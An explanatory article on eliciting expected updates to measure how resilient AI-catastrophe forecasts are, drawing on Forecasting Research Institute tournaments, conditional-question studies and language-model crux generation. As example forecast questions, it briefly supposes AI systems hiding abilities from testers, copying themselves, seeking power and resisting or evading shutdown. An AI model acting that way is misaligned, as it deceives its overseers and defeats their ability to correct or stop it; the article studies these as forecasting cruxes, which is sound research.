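# Eliciting expected updates to measure the resilience of AI risk forecasts

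## What an expected update is and why AI risk forecasters are asked for one

An expected update is how much a forecaster expects an estimate to change after learning the answer to a particular question. Researchers ask for it when they can't learn enough from the estimate alone. This is true of forecasts of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI), because thoughtful people give probabilities hundreds of times apart and nobody will learn for decades who was right.

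Two people can give the same probability but expect to revise it by different amounts. Suppose Ana and Ben both say that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. Ana knows that the coin is fair. Ben knows nothing about it and starts from a uniform prior, meaning that he treats every possible bias, from always-tails to always-heads, as equally likely. If the coin is tossed and lands heads, Ana stays at 50%, but Ben moves to 67% because heads is more likely from a coin that favors heads. Under a uniform prior, his probability of heads on the next toss is the number of heads seen plus one, divided by the number of tosses plus two, which here is 2/3. Tails would have moved him down to 33%. So before the toss, Ben should expect to move by about 17 percentage points, whichever way the coin lands, and Ana should expect not to move.

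The difference matters even before the toss. Ana and Ben would accept the same odds on a single head, but Ana's probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 and Ben's is 1/3 (a half times two thirds). A person can also hold a firm forecast without being certain about the coin. Someone who started with Ben's prior and had already watched 100 tosses, 50 of them heads, would go from 50% to only 50.5% after one more head.

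### Resilience

Ana's estimate is resilient and Ben's is not. Resilience is how little a probability would move under specified new evidence because much evidence already supports it. John Maynard Keynes had a similar idea in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), where he distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the "weight" of the evidence behind it. In his example, the probability of drawing a white ball from an urn may be a half whether we know that half the balls are white or know nothing about the proportions, but the judgment has more weight in the first case. New evidence always adds weight, whether it raises or lowers the probability.

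The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Resiliency, Propensities, and Causal Necessity* (1977), based his measure, resiliency, on how far the probability would move. To calculate it, one lists the things one might learn, finds the item or combination that would shift the probability furthest, and subtracts that shift from 1. If the list holds only the result of one toss, Ben scores 5/6 and Ana scores 1. Weight and resiliency usually go together, but not always. A jury may have heard three weeks of testimony and still reverse its view after one DNA result.

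These scores depend on which evidence is on the list. If Ben were allowed two tosses, a pair of heads would move him to 75%, so his score would fall to 3/4, even though his current opinion of the coin hasn't changed. Ana's perfect score also depends on the list. If it included a confession that somebody had swapped her coin for a two-headed one, she would move to 100%. A claim that an estimate is resilient is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the evidence. A forecaster's 5% for AI catastrophe might barely change in response to next year's benchmark scores, but change a great deal if an AI system were found to have been hiding its abilities from its testers.

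Some expected changes of mind should not count. *Disentangling some important forecasting concepts terms*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a forecaster with a 1% chance of suffering a brain injury that would make them believe the probability of an event is 90% instead of 10%. The injury would change the forecast without providing any information about the event.

### From conditional probabilities to an expected update

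A conditional probability is the probability of one thing if another is true. For example, Ben's 67% is the probability of a second head given a first. Most of the work on AI risk that uses conditional probabilities this way comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock run, and FRI's vocabulary is convenient.

The distant outcome is called the ultimate question, or U. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues define U as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This means either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A crux, or C, is a nearer event whose outcome would change the forecaster's probability of U. The paper's cruxes usually resolve by 2030.

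Writing P(U|C) for the probability of U if C happens, the expected update is

P(C) × |P(U|C) − P(U)| + P(not C) × |P(U|not C) − P(U)|

In words: take the size of the move if C happens and the size of the move if it doesn't, and average the two according to how likely each is. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a fairly informative crux with a worried forecaster who starts at 25% and gives C a 20% chance. If C happens she drops to 6.2%; if it fails to happen she rises to 29.7%. The moves are 18.8 and 4.7 points, and the weighted average is about 7.5 points. (C is good news in this example. A crux can point either way.)

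The weighting matters because people often use "crux" to mean an event that would change their mind dramatically if it occurred. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a red flag. Suppose a forecaster at 1% would jump to 50% after some astonishing event, but gives that event a one-in-a-thousand chance. Her expected update from it is about a tenth of a percentage point. An event with even odds that would move her to either 1.5% or 0.5% has an expected update of half a percentage point, five times as much. The red flag is still worth knowing about because it shows what she thinks danger would look like. But someone deciding which question to research this year, and hoping for an answer that changes her forecast, would do better with the second event.

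A small expected update does not prove that a forecaster has good evidence. She may have a lot of it, as Ana does, but she may also think C is irrelevant or be stubborn.

### Lewis's case against vague numbers

People who are unsure of an estimate tend to make it vague, saying "roughly 40%" or "fairly unlikely", often to keep their audience from relying on it too much. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2020) argues that this loses information. It recommends that a forecaster whose best guess is 0.37 say 0.37 and then say how resilient that guess is. It suggests doing this either subjectively, by saying that with another hour's thought the forecaster would expect to go up or down by a factor of two, or by giving a standard error of about 0.1.

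Blurring an estimate mixes up two things that a reader needs separately: the best estimate and its firmness. Someone who hears "fairly unlikely" can't tell whether the speaker has a firm 20% or a shaky 5%. The problem is worse when the probabilities are small and the stakes enormous. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Luisa Rodriguez remarked that "AI risk is high" might mean 2%, which is high given the consequences, or 40%, or 80%. Later, on the separate subject of how badly people judge small probabilities, Karger said that a podcast had asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction. In Karger's paraphrase, Khan said that she had to be an optimist, and then put it at about 15%.

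A weakness of Lewis's subjective form is that "another hour's thought" specifies the evidence poorly. An estimate might stay the same after the hour because the forecaster has run out of ideas. FRI's version replaces the hour with a named event that outsiders can observe, so they can later check whether the forecaster changed the estimate as promised.

### Why nobody can wait for the answer

Forecasters normally learn how good they are from results. A meteorologist who often forecasts a 70% chance of rain can check how often it rained on those days. The result of a forecast about AI catastrophe by 2100 comes too late to be useful, and a catastrophe may leave nobody to score the forecast. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because accuracy feedback is slow and there are too few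 good proxies for long-run outcomes.

Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most of the evidence on human forecasting concerns geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. How much accuracy declines over many decades is unknown, so a forecaster's past success doesn't establish that their long-range forecasts are accurate. A crux that resolves by 2030 can expose part of the reasoning behind a forecaster's probability of U while there is still time to act on it, though it can't be used to score that probability.

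### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI's first large attempt at the problem was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June through October 2022 with 169 participants. Williams, writing with FRI, divides them into 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts worked on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. The superforecasters were generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. About 500 people had applied, and research assistants judged who was an expert and in which field. Karger calls the participants a convenience sample of people willing to give four months to the exercise, some of them with ties to the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

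Every participant forecast the main risks to humanity for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. The work had four stages. Participants first forecast independently, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, FRI merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total.

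For the short-range questions, FRI set money aside to pay participants for accuracy in 2024 and 2030. That would not work for 2100, so on the long-range questions participants gave their own view, unpaid, and were rewarded for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. FRI calls this reciprocal scoring. Karger and his collaborators had tested it on 1,500 members of the public, split equally into three groups. The first group received no reward for accuracy, the second was rewarded based on real outcomes, and the third was rewarded for predicting the answers of a panel of superforecasters. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first. However, that test used short-range questions with answers. On questions about 2100, reciprocal scoring would reward people for predicting the panel's view even if that view were mistaken.

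Hadshar, also writing with FRI, reports these medians for AI, where extinction means fewer than 5,000 people left alive and catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
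| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The experts' median for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. General pessimism among experts would not explain this gap, because the two groups gave nearly identical figures for extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids. Their forecasts of near-term AI progress were also fairly close. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

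Four months of argument did little to bring the AI experts and superforecasters together. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the first, private stage to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger puts little weight on the movement, since news about AI safety may have caused it and many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. He also described unproductive exchanges, including one in which a participant cited a published estimate of the risk and a superforecaster replied that it was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence.

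*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the results, argues that the stalemate would be puzzling among ideal reasoners weighing weak evidence about a distant future. It is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them. In support, the paper reports that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long range. The overestimate does suggest bias, but the difference between their short-range and long-range forecasts is weaker evidence, because somebody who sincerely believes that the danger begins only when AI far surpasses human ability would show the same difference.

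An FRI survey of several hundred members of the public gives another reason to doubt how firmly anyone holds numbers like these. Their median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. FRI then showed the same people the true probabilities of eight or ten rare events and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, a drop by a factor of 600,000, although they had learned nothing about AI in between. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list in later work, several respondents chose the lowest remaining figure. At the time of the interview, FRI had not tried this on superforecasters or experts, who are presumably more used to small probabilities, though how much more is unknown.

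The tournament did not include questions of the form "if C happens, what is your probability of AI extinction?", but FRI asked a few in a survey afterwards. Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% if artificial general intelligence (AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labor, or to transform the world as much) arrives by 2070. Among the twenty-odd AI experts, it rose from 2% to 6%, a smaller proportional increase. Hadshar gives no matching figures for the case where such AI does not arrive by then, which are needed, along with the probability of arrival, to calculate an expected update.

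Readers of the results had simpler explanations for the stalemate. Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), suspected that many participants, perhaps including "AI experts" who built robot arms, had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Damien Laird complained that engagement declined over the months. Karger conceded some of this, saying that a few of the conversations he followed reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something they did not understand, though others were excellent. He also replied that critics can say people should have thought for longer in any study, and that this one had engaged its participants more than earlier work on the subject.

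That reply is fair but does not settle the matter. If the disagreement came from thin engagement and the wrong choice of experts, better-chosen people with more time to spend on AI alone should disagree less. If they still disagreed, it would help to know what evidence each side was waiting for. In April and May 2023, FRI examined both questions with 22 people, half of them skeptics and half worried specialists, and asked them to find the events by 2030 that would most change their estimates.

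## Choosing the evidence to ask about

Listing events that bear on AI risk is easier than finding one worth asking a forecaster about. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three candidate questions for forecasting whether the United States will have a recession in the next two years. "Will the U.S. economy show signs of weakness?" seems relevant but is too vague to resolve. Whether the Democrats win the House has a clear answer, but its connection to a recession is indirect. The best candidate is whether investment in AI data centers will plateau or contract in the next six months. It names a concrete event, although "plateau" still needs a definition, and either answer should change the estimated probability of a recession.

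A good crux resolves soon enough for the answer to be useful. Its criteria are clear enough that people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it happened. Both outcomes have a fair chance of occurring, and the forecaster's estimate would depend on which one did. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that a crux must not share its criteria with the ultimate question. "An AI system has killed nearly everyone by 2090" would score extremely well as a crux for extinction by 2100, but it is almost the same question.

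### Red flags and high-scoring cruxes

Only an unlikely event can raise a forecaster's estimate many times over. If she gives outcome U a 1% chance and event C a 50% chance, learning that C happened can at most double her estimate of U, because C and U together can't be more probable than U alone. If C has a 10% chance, learning that it happened can multiply her estimate by at most ten. In general, her new estimate can't exceed P(U) divided by P(C).

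Red flags are usually events of this kind, and most have a small expected update. The forecaster who would jump from 1% to 50% after a one-in-a-thousand event sees only a 0.05% chance that the event happens and U follows, which is a twentieth of her total risk. If the event doesn't happen, as she expects, her estimate will hardly change.

But an unlikely red flag can still be an excellent crux if scenarios that include it account for much of a forecaster's risk estimate. One superforecaster in an FRI study put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1%, and would have raised it to 10% if AI systems shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or the internet by 2030. This person gave the event only a 0.5% chance. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, half of the person's total estimate, so the estimate would fall by about half if the event didn't happen by 2030.

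### From interviews to 75 questions

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt so far to produce cruxes about AI risk. The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023 and began with interviews of 21 experts and three superforecasters. FRI found the experts through its funders and contacts. Thirteen of them put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 above 10%, and only one put it below 1%. For balance, FRI added the three superforecasters, who all put it below 10%. FRI kept the XPT's definition of extinction.

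Each interview took about an hour. Interviewees first gave a probability of extinction, then brainstormed events that might happen by an initial date, usually 2030, and would change that probability substantially. FRI asked for events they considered at least 10% likely, to exclude the more far-fetched warning signs. Each interviewee then picked one event, defined it more precisely and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened.

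The interview then moved to a later date, often 2050, and the interviewee looked for a further event that would strengthen the signal. A third might follow for 2070. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event changes the probability of those after it. In FRI's made-up disease example, learning that somebody is vaccinated halves their chance of infection, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies it by 3.5. The 10% minimum could apply to a later event's probability given an earlier one, so the chance of both happening could be as low as 1%.

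FRI promised $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas led to the most valuable questions, but its own staff wrote the questions. They drafted several versions of each idea, looked for ways each could resolve "yes" or "no" for the wrong reason, and adjusted thresholds that made one answer too certain. One expert had imagined a "warning shot" in which AI locks many people out of control over their own lives and the response is inadequate. The finished question leaves out the inadequate response and resolves "yes" if any of five things happens by 2030. One is that AI systems cut at least 1% of a country's population off from some or all of their money for a year. Another is that they stop at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election in a liberal democracy.

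This process produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters, who had all taken part in FRI's 2023 study and put the probability of extinction below 1%, spent about a minute on each question. FRI chose a shortlist using these quick judgments and rankings by colleagues who tried to answer as worried experts would. As a check on the filter, it also added two random questions that both groups had ranked in the bottom half. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question.

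Seven of the forecasters later considered all 16 combinations of outcomes for four leading questions. On average, they put the probability of extinction at 0.94%. They would multiply that by 10.7 if all four events happened and cut it to about a third if none did. Ratings of single questions aren't enough to calculate these figures, because the answers to two questions may carry much of the same information.

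### The comparison with popular questions

McCaslin and colleagues tested whether the effort was worthwhile by comparing 13 of the interview questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold Markets, two public forecasting sites. The superforecasters rated both sets. Each score is a percent of maximum, the percentage of the highest score possible for that forecaster, averaged over the raters. The five best interview questions appear below with three of the platform questions.

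| Question | Origin | Resolves by | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts judge that the world's response has not noticeably reduced the risk | Interviews | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interviews | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | Interviews | 2030 | 1.68% |
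| Developers have to shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | Interviews | 2050 | 1.59% |
| Experts judge that an extinction-level pathogen is possible and could be made cheaply | Interviews | 2030 | 1.37% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence | Platform | 2027 | 0.28% |
| An AI passes the Turing test in a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor | Platform | 2030 | 0.27% |
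| A language model beats a top grandmaster at chess | Platform | 2029 | 0.00% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Interview questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as platform questions for the same period (p = .025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .10). Some interview questions scored poorly, including one about AI systems buying goods on their own, which scored 0.02%, below most of the platform questions.

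### How far to trust the result

FRI picked the platform questions because they had attracted the most users, not because they were meant as indicators of extinction. It acknowledges that people often forecast on such questions because the subject interests them. It also compared them with a shortlist from the interviews, most of which had passed a filter, rather than with a random sample of the 75. The study therefore shows that setting out to write informative questions and then selecting among them works better than doing neither, but not that 24 interviews are necessary. A better comparison would have been with questions from a few forecasters given an afternoon to write the most informative ones they could.

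With only eight raters, one person can also decide the ranking. The question about people losing access to money and voting ranked second because of the superforecaster who would have gone from 0.1% to 10%. That person's score was 25% of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about half a percent. One strong opinion also raised the top question's score. McCaslin and colleagues defend using averages by arguing that an outlier in a small group may represent a real faction in a larger one. That is possible, but the same person's score on the identically worded question was only 1.8% two months earlier.

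The other one-minute scores were no more stable. Across the questions for 2030, there was almost no correlation (0.03) between the one-minute and 20-minute scores. Every rater gave the deep learning revenue question a zero in the first round, but it came second for 2030 in the final one. The two rounds agreed much better on the later questions, mainly because the same question scored far above the rest in both. After correction for the number of comparisons, no two questions in the final ranking differed significantly. The evidence that the interview questions beat the platform questions as a group is stronger than the evidence that any particular question is the best.

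Very low probabilities add to the instability. The raters' average for extinction was 0.25%, and a forecaster giving estimates that low may not have a clear sense of the difference between 0.1% and 0.2%, even though the risk doubles. Working through the scenarios may also change an estimate. Between the main survey and the exercise with 16 combinations, one superforecaster's estimate rose from 1% to 4.2% and another's from 0.1% to 0.4%. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether the exercise or the intervening months of AI news had caused the increases.

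The ranking also depends on who is asked. Eleven worried experts rated some of the same questions, with four to six answers for each. The question they rated most informative, at 14.7%, was whether the world would still lack an aligned artificial general intelligence in 2070, which scored 0.37% with the superforecasters. A platform question about machines matching graduate students in a two-hour exam before 2040 ranked third of 13 with the experts and twelfth with the superforecasters. The experts saw only two of the ten platform questions, so the ninefold advantage may not hold for them. They also rated the later questions far more informative than those for 2030, with averages of 5.9% and 0.63%. Asking only about cruxes that resolve soon may therefore leave out most of what would change a worried expert's mind.

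Even the direction of an update can be unclear. On average, the experts would have nearly doubled their estimate of extinction if AI shut people out of money or voting. Will Aldred, commenting on a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, objected that such an event might frighten governments into action and so reduce the risk. If a forecaster believes that both effects are strong, they may cancel out, and the question will score near zero even though the forecaster thinks it matters a great deal. The question writer can fix this by including the response in the question or asking about it separately. The top-scoring question includes it by requiring both the deaths and an ineffectual response.

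The process takes considerable work, with two dozen interviews, months of question-writing and then the ratings. Experts were happy to be interviewed but much less keen to rate questions afterwards. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and suggest that crowds or language models could do some of the drafting and filtering.

### Using language models to find cruxes

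Language models can already write questions with clear criteria. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models to draft 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company revenue forecasts. Further models checked each question for ambiguity, difficulty and whether a machine could find the answer. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 were left. A human forecaster examined 100 of these and would have canceled three as impossible to resolve. That suggests a failure rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% on Metaculus. However, the questions resolved within about three months, and most concerned topics such as court cases, regulation and the economy. Nobody measured whether the answers would inform a forecast about a distant outcome.

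A session at Manifest 2023, a forecasting conference, was an early test of how informative cruxes are. Half the participants wrote cruxes for hard long-range questions, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050, and the other half judged them by making conditional forecasts. The judges did not know that some of the cruxes came from a version of GPT-3.5 that the organizers had trained for the task. On average, they found the model's cruxes more informative than the people's, though the organizers call it a very small tournament.

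Dai and colleagues, who include Karger and other FRI researchers, built a larger test that does not rely on anyone's opinion of a crux. They took 293 questions from Polymarket, a betting site whose prices serve as probabilities of events. Eight language models each received up to ten news articles per question and proposed one crux that should resolve within a given 30-day window. Another model worked out whether and when the crux had resolved. The score depended on how far the question's market price moved from the day before the crux resolved to the day after, measured in bits (learning the result of a fair coin toss gives one bit).

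The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits. Picking a random moment in the window would have scored 0.007, because prices are always moving, and picking the best moment in hindsight would have scored 0.129. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. More capable models generally wrote better cruxes, so newer ones may do better. However, the test uses past events, so it isn't fair for models whose training data may include the outcomes. Claude's cruxes were of some practical use, since other models forecast the ultimate question more accurately when told how those cruxes had resolved.

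The wording of a crux can greatly affect its score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, for example, traders bet on whether any would be returned by the end of December. One model's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another's was whether a suspect would be arrested and charged. Police arrested two people on October 25, the price moved, and the first crux scored 0.135 bits. The charges came four days later, when traders already knew most of what mattered, and the second scored 0.002 bits. This kind of scoring probably could not work for AI extinction, because traders could not collect winnings if extinction occurred.

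Asking a model to list its cruxes may also be the wrong approach. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) define a crux as a factual point on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and which could have changed the conclusion. They collected many forecasts of each event, asked models to predict the cruxes without seeing the forecasts, and compared the predicted list with the cruxes they found. The models tended to name different issues from the ones that divided the forecasts. For 59 college basketball games, the researchers pooled up to 25 cruxes from each list and grouped those about the same question. Only 13% of the groups contained cruxes from both lists, while randomly shuffling the labels for which list each crux came from would have given 39%. On 15 Metaculus questions, the figures were 40% and 71%.

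Reber and colleagues count every crux equally, so the models might have missed only trivial ones, and most of the forecasts came from small models. Still, their method suggests a low-effort alternative to asking for a list: having a model forecast the same question many times, then looking for the facts on which the forecasts differ. Language models could draft and edit most of the candidates this way, but choosing among them still requires conditional forecasts from the people whose estimates are in question.

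### A checklist for candidate cruxes

- Will the answer arrive before somebody has to act on it? If not, look for an earlier sign of the same development.
- Would a skeptic and a worried expert agree on how the question resolved? If not, rewrite it with a threshold, a date and a source.
- Does a "yes" already contain part of the ultimate question? If so, reject it.
- Does the forecaster give both answers a fair chance? If one is very unlikely, multiply P(C) by P(U|C) and compare the result with P(U). If it is only a small share, move the event to a separate list of red flags.
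- Would the forecaster's estimate differ between a "yes" and a "no"? If not, check whether two opposing effects are canceling out, and split the question if they are.
- Will most of the news be out before the question formally resolves? If so, move the criterion to the moment when people will first learn it.
- Does the crux duplicate another on the list? If so, keep the one with the clearer criteria.

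## Asking for the conditional probabilities

To calculate an expected update, a researcher needs four numbers from the forecaster. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate them with a hypothetical forecaster, Alice. The crux in their example is whether, by 2030, AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down.

1. How likely is an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100? Alice says 20%. This is P(U).
2. How likely is the crux to happen? She says 35%, which is P(C).
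3. If it happens, how likely is the catastrophe? She says 28%, which is P(U|C).
4. If it doesn't happen, how likely is the catastrophe? The answer that fits her other three is 15.7%, which is P(U|not C).

It makes sense to ask for P(U) first, because thinking about a crux can change that estimate, and to ask for P(C) before the forecaster imagines a world in which C happened.

Some people will misread question 3 and give the probability that the crux and the catastrophe both happen, which for Alice is 9.8% (35% of 28%). Since that is well below her starting point of 20%, an event that alarms her would seem to reassure her. A researcher should suspect this mistake when a forecaster describes an event as frightening but gives it a low conditional probability. Counting makes the mistake less likely. Alice can imagine 1,000 possible futures, put the crux in 350 of them, and then say how many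 of those 350 end in catastrophe, which should be 98, or 28%.

Older work on decisions offers two more ways to ask for conditional probabilities. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti explained conditional probability through a bet that is called off if the condition fails. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the crux happens and the catastrophe follows, and the seller refunds the price if the crux never happens. Alice should consider $28 a fair price for it. Decision analysts also reverse the question and ask in what share of the futures that end in catastrophe AI would have shown these abilities by 2030. Alice's numbers imply 49%, compared with 31.5% of the futures without a catastrophe. If she believes that almost every catastrophe would follow an early sign of this kind, 49% will seem too low to her, and she should revise at least one of her estimates.

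### Asking about the other outcome or inferring it

FRI asked its forecasters only the first three questions and inferred the answer to the fourth. This is possible because P(U) has to equal the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the probability of each condition. FRI collected 647 sets of answers this way, so its forecasters made hundreds fewer judgments.

Inferring P(U|¬C) instead of asking for it means the forecaster never has to imagine the crux failing to happen, though for most cruxes that is the more likely outcome. Errors in the other answers also carry over into the inferred number, and they grow when the crux is likely. Suppose a forecaster has a P(U) of 10% and gives the crux an 80% chance. If she says 11% for P(U|C), the inferred P(U|¬C) is 6%. If she says 12%, it is 2%. A difference of one percentage point, which may only reflect rounding, cuts the inferred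 risk by two thirds.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* instead asks for all four numbers. In its example, an expert starts with a P(U) of 10%, but the expert's answers to the other three questions imply 13%. The post does not require the numbers to agree, arguing that if considering the crux changed the expert's mind about U, the crux was informative. That is sometimes true, but a careless answer produces the same mismatch, and the only way to tell a change of mind from a careless answer is to show the expert both figures and ask which to keep. With dozens of candidate cruxes, a reasonable compromise is to infer the fourth number at first and ask for it directly once the list is down to the best few.

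### What an event would cause and what it would reveal

FRI asked participants for their probability of an existential catastrophe "conditional on this question resolving positively". Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that people could interpret this in two ways. On the causal or "all else equal" reading, the forecaster estimates how much the event itself would raise or lower the risk. On the evidential or "all things considered" reading, the forecaster also considers what the event would reveal about the world. In their example, AI regulation might reduce the risk, but if governments have passed it by 2030, they may have done so because AI developed in alarming ways.

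Some invented numbers show how much the answers can differ. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI will look dangerous by 2030. Without a safety law, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if AI looks dangerous and 2% if it doesn't. The law would cut the risk by a quarter in either case. Legislators have an 80% chance of passing it if AI looks dangerous but only a 10% chance if it doesn't. Before any of this is known, the overall risk is 6.2%. Somebody who then learns only that the law has passed should raise their estimate to 12%, even though the law reduces the risk, because its passage means that AI probably looks dangerous. Somebody who learns only that it has failed should lower their estimate to 3.6%.

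An expected update measures how much a forecaster would change an estimate on learning something, so it needs the evidential answer. Rosenberg and colleagues believe, based on participants' comments, that most of them answered this way. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. A worried participant, whom FRI calls Xander, would have lowered their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to about 25%, because such growth would mean that humanity had survived at least a year with AI at or above human ability. Across both groups, ten people would have raised their estimates, eight would have lowered them, and four would not have changed them.

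These answers are therefore weak evidence about which policies would help. On a question about AI regulation, the median worried participant put the risk at 18% if the regulation passed and 27.8% if it didn't. Participants may have expected the rules to work, but they may also have thought that a government able to pass them would be good at handling AI in other ways.

A forecaster's written reasons often show whether they read the question as causal or evidential. "This would slow the developers down" is a causal reason, while "this would mean that something had gone badly wrong" is an evidential one. A researcher who wants both numbers should ask for both. For the evidential number, she can tell the forecaster to suppose they have learned that the event happened and to consider everything it suggests about the world. For the causal number, she can tell them to suppose that a coin toss decided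 whether the event happened. In the example above, the risk would then be 5.6% with the law and 7.4% without it, and the difference is the law's effect.

### Why conditional markets have the same problem

Prediction markets can produce conditional probabilities without a questionnaire. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if C and U both happen and refunds the price if C doesn't happen, much as in de Finetti's bet. The contract's price is then an estimate of P(U|C). The economist Robin Hanson proposed choosing policies with such markets. Traders would bet in one market on how things will go if the government adopts a policy, and in another on how they will go if it doesn't. The government would adopt the policy if the prices implied better results with it than without it.

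Nobody could collect on a bet about extinction, so suppose that U in the example of the safety law is a serious accident instead. Traders who understood the situation perfectly would pay 12 cents for the contract conditional on the law passing and 3.6 cents for the one conditional on it failing. Legislators who took the gap for the effect of the law would conclude that it more than triples the risk and vote it down, even though it cuts the risk by a quarter. The traders would have priced the conditional probabilities correctly, but the legislators needed to know how much the law would change the risk.

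The problem shrinks as traders learn what the legislators know, as defenders of these markets point out. Once everybody can see that AI looks dangerous, the prices in the example become 15 cents with the law and 20 cents without it, which reflects the law's actual effect. But traders would have to know about everything that affects both the vote and the danger, including what officials have heard in private and how competent the government is, and they are unlikely to know all of it.

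Deciding by a real coin toss would solve this, but few legislatures would agree to it. Tossing a coin in only one case out of 20 doesn't help much if the contracts count in all 20, because the prices will still mostly reflect the ordinary votes. If the contracts count only when a coin is tossed, the prices are right, but traders get their money back 95% of the time and have little reason to do research. A forecaster can at least imagine the coin toss without a legislature having to hold one.

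### Different events behind the same answer

Alex Lawsen, who commented on a draft of the FRI report, pointed out that two forecasters may picture different events when they suppose that a question has resolved "yes". For the question "Will an AI resist being shut down?", someone who already thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a system holding out against powerful governments, while a skeptic may imagine a trivial incident that only technically meets the criteria. If so, the first will report a large update and the second hardly any. They will seem to disagree about what the evidence means, even though they might have updated by the same amount if they had been shown the same event.

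Comments on another of FRI's questions show this happening, though not always in the direction Lawsen suggested. The question was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off outside the laboratory. James, a skeptic, noted that the models might only barely have these abilities, and that the question did not require them to use the abilities or harm anyone. Kim, also a skeptic, would have gone from 0.02% to 5% "if this happens for real", but said that this depended on whether the models had merely passed some researchers' toy threshold. Ume, from the worried group, pictured a less dangerous event than Kim did and would have gone down from 60% to 3%. Ume thought that nobody would dare to test a dangerous system so openly,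 and so mostly imagined a well-behaved AI demonstrating what it could do.

The ultimate question can run into the same problem. One skeptic raised their estimate partly because they noticed that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction came later. They then lowered it from 0.3% to 0.2%, partly because they worked out that a world economy below $1 trillion a year would mean the deaths of at least 85% of humanity.

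Decision analysts have an old test for wording. They ask whether a clairvoyant, who knows every fact about the future but can't ask what the writer meant, could answer the question. This version of a shutdown question fails:

> If an AI resists being shut down by 2030, how would that affect the chance of an existential catastrophe?

"Resists" could cover a chatbot that argues when a user threatens to turn it off. "Affect" invites a causal answer, and there is no request for a number. A better version would be:

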